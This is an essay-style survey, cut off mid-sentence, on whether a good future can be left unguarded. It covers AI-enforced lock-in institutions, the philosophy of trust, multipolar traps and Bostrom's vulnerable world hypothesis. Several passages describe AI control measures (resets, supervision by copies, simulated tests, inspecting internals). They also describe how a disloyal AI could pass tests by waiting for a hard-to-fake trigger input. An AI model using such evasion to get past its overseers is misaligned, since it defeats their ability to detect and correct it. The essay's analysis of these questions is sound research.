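# Whether a secured good future can be trusted to last without continued oversight

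## What it means to secure a good future and leave it alone

A secured state is a good condition that a civilisation has reached and that someone has taken steps to make last. This section is about whether anyone can then reasonably stop watching over it and give up the power to step in. People who think about humanity's long-term future mostly ask how to reach a good state, not what to do afterwards. The question belongs partly to philosophy and partly to long-term strategy, and it draws on the philosophy of trust and on work about existential risk, which is risk to humanity's long-term potential. AI is relevant because some writers expect a machine to end up guarding the secured state.

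In a hypothetical example, a council has kept a settled, peaceful civilisation safe for 1,000 years. It inspects the laboratories where somebody might build a catastrophic weapon, arbitrates when cities quarrel, and can overrule any of them. "Oversight" here means watching while keeping the power to correct. The councillors are now thinking of standing down, which means dissolving the council for good, so that nobody could call it back.

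They face three questions at once. Can the peace last? Could they, or anyone, know that it will? And should they stop guarding it?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean answering yes to the others. The peace might be durable even if nobody can find that out, and then a careful council would not be foolish to stay, even though staying would bring no benefit. Or the councillors might know the peace will hold and still have a reason to stay, because a lasting peace may fall well short of the best life their people could have, and a council with powers could improve it. Councillors who expect the peace to fail some day without them might still think they ought to go, if they believe people have a right to run their own affairs and take their own risks.

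It is easy to confuse whether a good future will last with whether we know it will. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought analysis by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of whether advanced AI could make institutions extremely durable, offers a useful way to separate the two. It defines an institution as very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, using the probability that a hyper-informed observer would give after seeing the histories of millions of civilisations like ours. Even this observer can't predict the weather centuries ahead, so some uncertainty remains, and our own ignorance adds more. A councillor who says "it's 50% likely that the peace is very stable" means there are even odds that the observer would consider the peace almost certain to last. Her colleague might instead be sure that the observer would give the peace a 50% chance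 of lasting. The two would accept roughly the same bets on the distant future, but only the councillor has much to gain from further study before the vote.

### Who does the guarding

A guardian is any person, institution or machine whose job is to keep a state good. The council could leave its civilisation in any of four arrangements.

- No guardian. Habit, wealth or a balance of forces keeps the state going, and nobody has the job of keeping it so. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives a possible case from the far future: if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start could hold them indefinitely, with no one in charge of the whole.
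- A guardian that nobody oversees. MacAskill imagines a power without rivals that gives an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any task a person can) the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with the means to do it. The rulers store copies in many places and reload the original now and then to check that its working versions haven't drifted. The guardian thus checks itself, and no outsider needs to have a say.
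- A guardian under oversight. An institution can be, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman put it, stable in the face of everything but certain people's decisions. They think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except through a few endorsed channels, such as voting or moral reflection.
- Direct control. The council goes on doing the work itself.

A lot of disagreement about securing a good future comes from confusing the claim that it can last without *our* intervention with the claim that it can last without *anyone's*. The first claim is weaker and much easier to defend, because it allows for some other guardian who steps in every day.

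Someone who describes a superb machine guardian, then, has given the council a reason to think it could retire. He hasn't touched the view that good states always need guarding, and his own proposal rather assumes it. Likewise, an opponent who proves that the guarding can never stop has left it open whether the councillors must be the ones to do it. The word "our" also slides about. It might mean the council, or the civilisation's citizens, or human beings as opposed to machines, and a state could easily do without the council while depending heavily on the citizens. (Citizens who vote and teach their children manners are intervening all the time in a loose sense. "No guardian" has to mean that nobody holds the job, since a state in which nobody does anything isn't worth discussing.)

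### Three definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean an event after which some important feature of the world is more or less settled. They disagree about what it means for a feature to be settled.

Toby Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. He defines lock-in, in a passage quoted by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition works well when nobody can change them, but badly when somebody could and never will. If a council could lift its ban on a weapon any afternoon, but everyone who knows the councillors is certain they never will, the ban looks about as settled as anything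 could be, even though it is easy to change. MacAskill thinks that cases like this, where the powerful could alter society but won't, are among the central ones the word "lock-in" should cover.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a related complaint, that it is unclear for whom changes must be impossible under Ord's definition. If engineers build a guardian that dislikes certain changes, it is hard to say whether the guardian has the option of making them, and Ord's definition depends on the answer.

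Their own definition is about prediction. A feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. Extinction qualifies, and so would a moment when independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and permanently lose the ability to coordinate. The steadfast councillors also qualify, because the definition concerns what they will do, regardless of their powers. A feature can even keep changing after it locks in. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete to become the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's form of government might change a great deal over time, but the outcome of the contest would still alter what one should expect of the far future.

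Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition can't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess for ever from a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it probably won't change its mind, though it would still listen. That distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to leave a good state alone. Under the definition, it also matters how the council stands down. If it dissolves and puts nothing in its place, the range of likely futures probably widens, so standing down may undo a lock-in. Handing everything to a guardian that nobody can overrule narrows the range and so creates a lock-in.

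MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of "lock-in" he knows, though he finds the term awkward. He points out that the concept has no sharp boundary, because nothing specifies how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He still uses the word, but his central concept is persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. A world dictator who might one day cede power or rethink his values may have locked in nothing on Ord's definition, but his rise would clearly count as persistent path-dependence for MacAskill, because it makes entrenchment more likely and open debate rarer.

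MacAskill's concept excludes whatever would have happened anyway. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list, but don't endorse, a view that moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to the same higher goal. If that were true, the resulting state could last until the stars burn out without any path-dependence. MacAskill also requires predictability, so an effect that lasts a billion years doesn't count if nobody could have foreseen its value.

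The council cares about persistence, meaning whether the features that made the state worth securing continue, and none of the three is quite the same as that. Peace could persist while languages, borders and religions all changed, and it could also end while many other things became locked in.

### Low risk, and risk that stays low

Ord uses a separate term, "existential security", for safety that lasts. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and discusses his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord says humanity has to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger, and also protect it by setting up long-term safeguards. Keeping the risk low is harder than it sounds, as some simple arithmetic shows.

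The hazard rate of a state is the chance per unit of time that the state ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate stays at *h* per century, the chance of lasting *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the state lasts 1/*h* centuries on average. If the council's peace had a hazard rate of 1% per century, the figure Ord uses as an example, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand, and roughly one chance in 23,000 of surviving a hundred thousand.

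If the hazard rate instead falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is the product 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, or about 90.46%. An unlimited future then carries about as much risk in total as the first thousand years at the constant rate. Ten quiet centuries are likely in either case, so the council's record is weak evidence for one over the other. The rate doesn't strictly have to keep falling. As *What is existential security* points out, a steady risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years, and the lifespan of the stars may keep the future from lasting longer than that anyway.

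Existential security is compatible with all four arrangements, since it leaves open who lowers the hazard rate and who keeps it low. Ord writes of a continuing commitment to reduce risk, and of institutions to investigate and manage it, which sounds like guarding. But he also thinks that some actions lower the risk for many centuries at once, and that new technological dangers may run out, which might leave a guardian with little to do. Existential security also covers less than the council wants to protect. A civil war from which humanity later recovered would end the peace without being an existential catastrophe, so the hazard rate for the peace could be far higher than the hazard rate for humanity's potential.

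### Trust and reliance

The council might naturally ask whether it can trust the peace to last, or trust a guardian to keep it. Philosophers mean something fairly specific by trust, and most distinguish it from reliance.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, and later writers start from her distinction. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Trusting someone means depending on her good will. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After a poisoning scare, for example, they still buy food from the local shop and count on the security guards to frighten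 off poisoners.

Baier then adds discretion. When A trusts B with some valued thing C, B has to use judgement in looking after it. This discretion makes trust worth having, but it is also dangerous, because B can abuse it and disguise the abuse as an honest mistake. B can also be untrustworthy while meaning well, like Baier's babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. A guardian of a civilisation could fail in the same way, by improving things that nobody had asked it to touch.

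Other philosophers base trust on something other than good will. Katherine Hawley bases it on commitment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. If a colleague always happens to bring too much lunch, I may rely on her to feed me, but I trust her to do so only if she has in some way committed to it. Both accounts require the trusted party to be an agent, so they are hard to apply to the council's first arrangement, which has no guardian who could have good will or promise anything.

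C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust in which the trusted thing need not be an agent. To trust X to do P is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. An experienced climber trusts her rope in this sense because she doesn't think about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground just as much, but he tests every step, so he doesn't trust it. Nguyen stopped trusting other drivers after a head-on collision. He thought no worse of their intentions and depended on them just as heavily, but he could no longer do so without questioning what they would do. He presents this as one form of trust among others, not as a replacement for Baier's.

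Trust is incompatible with constant checking. Nguyen holds that we trust in order to free our limited minds for other work, and checking at every step prevents that. A person can examine a rope at length before trusting it, and can reconsider later if there is serious cause for alarm, but trusting it means no longer reconsidering over ordinary doubts. Baier locates the difficulty in the relationship. She calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, even when the roots were healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. It seems wrong to say that he still trusts the friend.

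There is no sharp line between trusting and checking. Slight monitoring and planning for failure both seem compatible with trust. A parent can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance and still trust them. Less checking isn't always better, either. *Baier's Hume* summarises Baier's later list of the ways trust goes wrong, which includes trust reduced to continual testing and trust so excessive that nobody dares to check anything for fear of giving offence.

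So a council that audits its guardian every week is relying on it rather than trusting it, perhaps sensibly. A council that directly controls everything has even less use for trust. Baier wrote in a later article, quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, that only those with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them, and so an all-powerful God could not. If the council leaves a guardian in charge with nobody over it, the council may be trusting it in Baier's sense, provided the guardian is capable of good will. If it leaves no guardian, it can only rely on the peace to last, because a peace has no good will to trust.

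Standing down also goes further than what either philosopher describes. Nguyen's climber can start worrying about her rope again if she sees a frayed strand, and she can climb down. But a council that has permanently dissolved itself can no longer act on its doubts, even if they are well founded.

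## The case that stable institutions could keep a good future safe

A council that can't count on peace lasting by itself could leave behind an institution designed to preserve it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe in detail how one might build such an institution. Their argument assumes AGI that costs no more than human workers, but it doesn't require superintelligence. They don't claim that a stable institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since engineers might need more time to develop systems with the right stabilising features.

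The argument is that founders can store their values without loss and build AI systems that pursue those values and catch each other if their goals start to drift. If an institution made of such systems starts out with uncontested military and economic power, it could then withstand almost any disruption.

### Storing what the founders wanted

A written text would preserve little of what the council wants. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing minds instead. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a particular human brain on a computer) becomes possible, the councillors could leave copies of themselves for later generations to consult. If it doesn't, they could spend a long time explaining to an AI what they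 mean by "peace", going through the awkward cases one by one, and then store that AI.

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and bits occasionally flip. Digital error correction stores extra information so that a computer can detect and correct flipped bits. The simplest method is to keep several copies and give each bit the value it has in most of them.

In the comments on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. The reply assumes that each bit has a probability *p* of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping each day, a rate for ordinary computer memory not optimised for stability. The computer keeps *N* copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value.

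With only one copy, there is no majority to correct a flip. A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the average bit flips more than five times, and the chance that it never flips is about 0.4%. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3*p*², or 7 × 10⁻²², where *p* is the daily chance that a given copy flips. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the daily chance is about 10*p*³, or 3 × 10⁻³².

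| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a billion years | Errors in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | About 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | About 1 in 80 quintillion | Probably none (a 0.01% chance of any) |

Keeping five copies instead of three takes two-thirds more storage and makes errors about 20 billion times rarer. This is why storage is one of the parts of the argument that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about.

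The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true when an earthquake destroys a whole machine, so the same reply adds backup sites. With five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and lost copies replaced within a day, the chance that at least one site is working throughout the billion years is about 99.96%. Five copies at each of five sites take 25 times the original storage. Another comment raised the worry that a civilisation using 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. The answer was that it needs this much redundancy only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

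The archive's reliability depends mostly on the daily reset. If five copies sat untouched for a billion years, each would flip about five times, and the majority would be no more reliable than a coin toss. So even the archive, which sounds like the most passive part of the plan, needs something to hold the vote every day, keep the electricity on and replace hardware as it wears out.

### Why a perfect copy can still drift

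Error correction ensures that a computer stores the right data and runs the right program. It can't stop a program that is running correctly from arriving at different values. Suppose the council's machine reads a thousand years of new philosophy and concludes that an occasional war is good for people's characters. No bit has flipped by accident and all five copies of its memory match, so the daily vote will preserve the new opinion just as it preserved the old one.

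Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't count on the machine keeping its goals in a separate file that learning never touches. If it did, the founders could avoid this problem by protecting the file. Human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values might be too. Most goals also depend on concepts that can shift. A machine whose job is to prevent war has to decide what counts as war, and it may revise its answer when people start fighting in some new way.

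The machine also has to start with the right goals. The three authors accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. They argue that a stable institution needs to solve only a relatively easy version of it. The systems need to be only about as capable as humans. They don't have to compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution can keep it out of use, so the builders can use slow and wasteful methods, such as examining a single system's thinking at enormous length. The systems' values don't have to match the founders' exactly, either. A machine that enforces a weapons ban can get some edge cases wrong, provided it stops every egregious use and rarely interferes with normal life.

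Part of this reasoning assumes that the institution is already dominant, but it has to become dominant somehow, perhaps with the help of AI that nobody had time to examine. In the forum discussion, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's side concedes that alignment with limited time still seems like a hard problem. If it goes unsolved, the three expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so the council probably couldn't go back to its old way of doing things.

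Supposing the goals are right at the start, the authors have several suggestions for keeping them right:

- Restart the originals as judges. When a new or high-stakes question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. The briefing might sway the verdict, so the institution can start several copies, inform them in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer.
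- Reset the workers often. A system doing a job that needs little memory can go back to a well-tested state before experience changes it much.
- Supervise the systems that can't be reset. A researcher may need years of context. Copies that have spent much less time on the topic can approve each new insight or design. They won't always know whether a step is wise, but they can block catastrophic ones.
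- Refuse dangerous inquiry. If some line of thought tends to change the systems' values, the institution can keep them away from it and settle for a worse answer. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress as well.

Majority voting also helps when many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, because the vote cancels out drift that is effectively random. It doesn't protect against an argument that persuades all of them.

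Supervisors would also run tests, for example by putting a copy of a system in a simulated crisis. Since the testers are at least as capable as the system under test, they should notice any clue that would give the simulation away. Some inputs are hard to fake, though. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw something difficult to produce and easy to recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would put a system under supervision whenever it met an input unlike anything in its tests, and would also inspect its internal computations for bad intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AGI with a high degree of transparency. (A tester might itself pick up the idea it was testing for. It would then be up to the unaffected testers to raise the alarm and have everyone reset.)

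The most interesting objection in the forum discussion is that a civilisation could lock in its values and still be misled by flawed reasoning. In the commenter's example, the civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the best balance of pleasure over pain. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design of "hedonium", a material made to generate as much pleasure as possible, would work twice as well as the old one. But the argument exploits a flaw that is widespread in the civilisation's reasoning, and the new design is optimised for something else. Restarting the original judges wouldn't help if they had the same flaw. The commenter also couldn't see how anyone would design a filter that reliably caught all such arguments.

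The reply broadly agrees about civilisations that want to keep thinking. They could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AIs review it, and the reply's guess is that competent and open-minded ones would probably get things right. It is more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views. When someone asked how a society could block dangerous reasoning in practice, the suggestion was to be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most AIs narrow jobs and allowing none of them to do anything resembling ethics, though the same reply says this seems like a bad idea.

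Resets seem limited because they remove whatever the machine picked up after the founding, including any insight that might have exposed a mistake the founders made.

### Withstanding everything else

An institution that has spread copies of its AI systems and essential resources around the Earth can recover from any local disaster. Worldwide disasters are rare. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 this century, and they expect an AI civilisation to be much hardier than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years. Machines running on nuclear power or stored energy could wait that out, and they are immune to biological diseases.

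The remaining threat is deliberate attack. If loyal AI systems do all the essential work, nobody can bring the institution down by going on strike, so a rebel has to do something actively harmful. To prevent this, the institution could, in principle, assign an AI to watch each person. As a rough guide to the cost, the authors estimate that about $10 an hour in 2022 would rent hardware with probably at least the processing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall a long way.

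They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go this far. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy it, building forces that could rival its own, or escaping into unclaimed space to build a competitor. It probably wouldn't need to control opinion, because its machines would stay loyal however unpopular it became. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised world would survive might do worldwide damage in a centralised one. An alien civilisation is the exception, because it might already be stronger at first meeting, though the models they cite suggest that any meeting is probably billions of years away.

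They think storage and resistance to disruption "seem solid", but they are less certain about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. There, they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't show that they have ruled out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they suggest assigning that possibility a probability of at least 20%.

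These arguments are about whether such an institution is feasible. They mostly leave aside whether anyone will build one, and they aren't a general recommendation to do so. One commenter in the forum discussion found this unsatisfying, because if the only workable method threw away 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that the method worked. The council likewise needs to know what the peace would be like after all the precautions, as well as whether it would last.

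Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that some kind of stability is likely anyway. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one over a long enough time. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that a society open to change keeps having chances to become closed, while a few years under one that wants lock-in could settle things indefinitely. He says he is far from confident in his thinking on this. The argument, however, gives no reason to expect that the stable state would be good.

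### MacAskill's additions

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill summarises this argument and adds other ways the future could become settled, such as immortality. Until now, nobody's values have stayed in power for very long unless other people carried them on, because everybody dies. Digital minds wouldn't age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Unless outsiders interfered, the regime could last indefinitely.

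Rulers who did die could design their successors by choosing the preferences of future AIs, and perhaps of their own biological descendants. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship could design its citizens to approve of it, so people are wrong to imagine a population that secretly hates the regime. Such a regime would not need to watch its citizens. Values could also persist without a dictator if each generation made the next one share its moral views. People might also modify their own minds, for instance so that they could not doubt their religion.

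Two other changes would make a settled order harder to disrupt. At technological maturity, when a society has discovered essentially everything it could, no new invention can upset the balance of power. Defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it, could make a balance between several powers permanent. This helps with a weak point in the earlier argument, which relies mostly on a single dominant institution. Karnofsky thought competition between societies was the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. But he thought it might end if one power got far enough ahead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend.

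Treaties might also help keep a good future safe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe two nations that verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty, or build "treaty bots" to enforce it. Such a treaty could last forever, even if both nations came to regret it.

Institutions could build this stability in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold on to power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

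If the first period lasts a decade, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and each has a 5% chance of failure, it takes 17 periods to pass a million years, and the chance of lasting that long is about 42% (0.95¹⁷). A government with a constant 5% risk per decade would have essentially no chance. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, the chance of never failing is about 90%. So the leaders can start without knowing how to last for ever, but they do need to keep improving their hold on power. The odds depend heavily on whether the risk per period falls or stays the same.

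Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already noticed that stability could build up gradually. They also point out that a group could make society safe before settling its values, then spend hundreds of years working out what it wanted. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, which MacAskill wrote later in 2025, applies the idea of gradual build-up to reflection: a short period of reflection could be used to secure a longer one. The council could therefore try to give its successors a century to think and leave them to secure the next.

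MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the standard deviation were 30 points on some scale of value, the variance would be 900. A fall of a third would reduce the variance to 600 and the standard deviation to about 24.5, so most of the uncertainty about how well the future goes would remain after this century.

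### The guardian that never leaves

Even if the whole argument works, it supports only the weaker claim that a good state can last without *our* intervention. The councillors could retire and their civilisation could forget them, but the machines would still have to vote on bits, restart judges and look out for weapons every day for as long as the peace lasts.

A good future might last with no guardian if its values stabilised on their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values might do so by default, without much dedicated effort, if technology matured, people stopped dying, anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal, and no set of goals gave an AI a competitive advantage. They call this combination "not very unlikely". A comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his own paper, makes the simpler argument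 that values and institutions will change more slowly after a period of rapid transformation, because the technological, economic and demographic change that drives much of their change will have slowed greatly.

That is plausible, but change may still not be slow enough for a good future to last. A state with a hazard rate of 0.01% per century, a hundred times lower than the figure in Ord's example, still lasts only a million years on average. And a world that settles down by default will keep whatever values happen to be powerful at the time.

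The same methods could also preserve bad values. Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default", and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe. Their main reply is that doing without stability is also dangerous, because some of it may be necessary to stop bad values from taking hold permanently later. They also favour endorsed channels of change, which would keep such an institution flexible. MacAskill points out that leaving one's values unprotected can look reckless to anybody, whether a liberal who doesn't want to risk a fascist takeover or a fascist who doesn't want to risk a liberal one.

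It may be easier to preserve bad values than good ones. A regime that doesn't mind stagnation, total surveillance or a ban on philosophy can use every safeguard on the list, while a decent society would want to do without several of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that wants to stay in power, obey its population's wishes, and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology leads people to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of those aims, a problem a tyranny wouldn't have. MacAskill also thinks that would-be world dictators, who may be the ones choosing the values, are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

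The arrangement could also harm the minds inside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could probably manage with much less than constant surveillance, and that it could prevent revolutions while still letting people change the system by voting. Resetting and testing the guardians is harder to defend if they can suffer. To show how much testers could learn about a digital mind, the three use the analogy of having unlimited copies of a human being. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, some of them highly stressful, give some copies drugs, alter their neurochemistry, and keep some in simulated environments for years. These tests would be very informative, but it would be monstrous to do them to somebody who hadn't agreed.

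Narrow, tool-like AI could perhaps do some of the work, and would probably be useful because its limited scope makes it more predictable. If it had no experiences, resetting it wouldn't wrong anyone. But the judges have to understand what the founders cared about, and a copy of a human brain that could do that would be hard to dismiss as a tool.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that nobody knows what makes a system conscious, or what should count as death for a mind that can be copied and restored from an earlier saved state. They also warn that developers will have an incentive to train AIs to say that they like serving or aren't sentient, whether or not it's true. If an AI guardian cheerfully accepts its next reset, that is therefore poor evidence that the reset is harmless. Concern for the welfare of AI systems could rule out some methods of controlling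 them. More freedom could make it easier for them to seize power, but it could also give them less reason to deceive anyone or to want to take over.

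## The case that a good future always needs guarding

The machine guardians that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe keep working for as long as the good state lasts. On a more pessimistic view, every good state would need something like them, because new threats keep arising and somebody has to deal with each one. Ord describes existential security as a place a civilisation can reach. For the pessimist, safety is more like keeping a leaky boat afloat, which the crew can do for a very long time, but only if they keep bailing. On this view, a council that dissolved itself after 1,000 peaceful years would be wrongly assuming that the peace it had maintained would last without it.

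### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far people have pulled out white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one, a civilisation that keeps inventing will eventually pull it out.

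Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists found that out only by investigating. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In his optimistic version of the story, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

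Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now, so that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

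The council's civilisation has left the default condition, since the council can inspect any laboratory and overrule any city. Dissolving the council would return the civilisation to that condition. If the hypothesis is true, a thousand years without a catastrophe offer little reassurance, because the laboratories have kept making discoveries throughout that time.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, though a nicer approach than watching people, would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities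 span three to six orders, the chance that the number required falls in that gap is 5% to 10%.

Not every black ball needs a murderer, either. A technology might reward whichever state strikes first, or let billions of people each save a little money by doing something that is ruinous in total. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world. He concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them, and that the two together would suffice for most cases. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. If it cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. (He says plainly that such powers could also serve a tyrant.)

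Bostrom doubts that anyone could form a new council in time if the current one left and a danger then appeared. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With a biological weapon, a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. The power to intervene would have to exist beforehand, though a government could keep it mostly in reserve. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to giving up that power than to using it less.

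The hypothesis doesn't quite establish that guarding must last forever. It applies only if technology keeps developing, and a technologically mature civilisation would have nothing left to invent, though it would still have its existing inventions. Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless it loses the dangerous technology. Whether a mature civilisation could stop guarding therefore depends on whether defence ends up easier than attack, which nobody knows yet. A civilisation could also stop inventing early, but somebody would have to enforce the ban.

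### Losing what was good without losing the peace

The council's civilisation could lose most of what made it worth protecting without anybody attacking it. Suppose all its cities keep a weekly day of rest. One city abolishes it and sells its goods more cheaply, and the others have to do the same or lose their trade. Soon nobody rests and no city has gained on its neighbours. Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls such situations multipolar traps, in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and eventually everyone has sacrificed it. *Notes on Moloch (ancient god of child sacrifice)*, a reader's summary of the essay, describes the result as the same relative status and worse absolute status.

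These traps haven't consumed everything, which Alexander attributes partly to spare resources, physical limits and coordination. Rich cities can afford to lose some trade, workers who never rest fall ill, and the council can forbid Sunday shifts. He argues that technological change will weaken all of these restraints. For example, machines that never tire would remove the physical limit.

Bostrom had described a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Unregulated evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to control evolution could prevent this.

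Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic, because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That seems right where the temptation is small. Customers might pay slightly more for goods from cities that keep the day of rest, and the custom could then survive without anyone guarding it. But slight generosity wouldn't be enough if abolishing the day halved prices. The custom would then need either a great deal of generosity or a council to protect it.

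Competition also matters only if losing has consequences. If territory is much easier to defend than to take, as MacAskill thinks it might be in space, a self-sufficient settlement could keep its day of rest even if its neighbours worked without one. Competition is therefore a strong reason to guard a crowded, interdependent civilisation, but a weaker one if the civilisation is scattered and its parts can ignore each other.

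### How low the risk has to go

People who hope for existential security often accept that existential risk is high today but expect it to fall. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is that this risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) works out how large the drop would have to be and asks whether there are good reasons to expect it.

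He starts with a simple model that he extends from Ord's work. Every century has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

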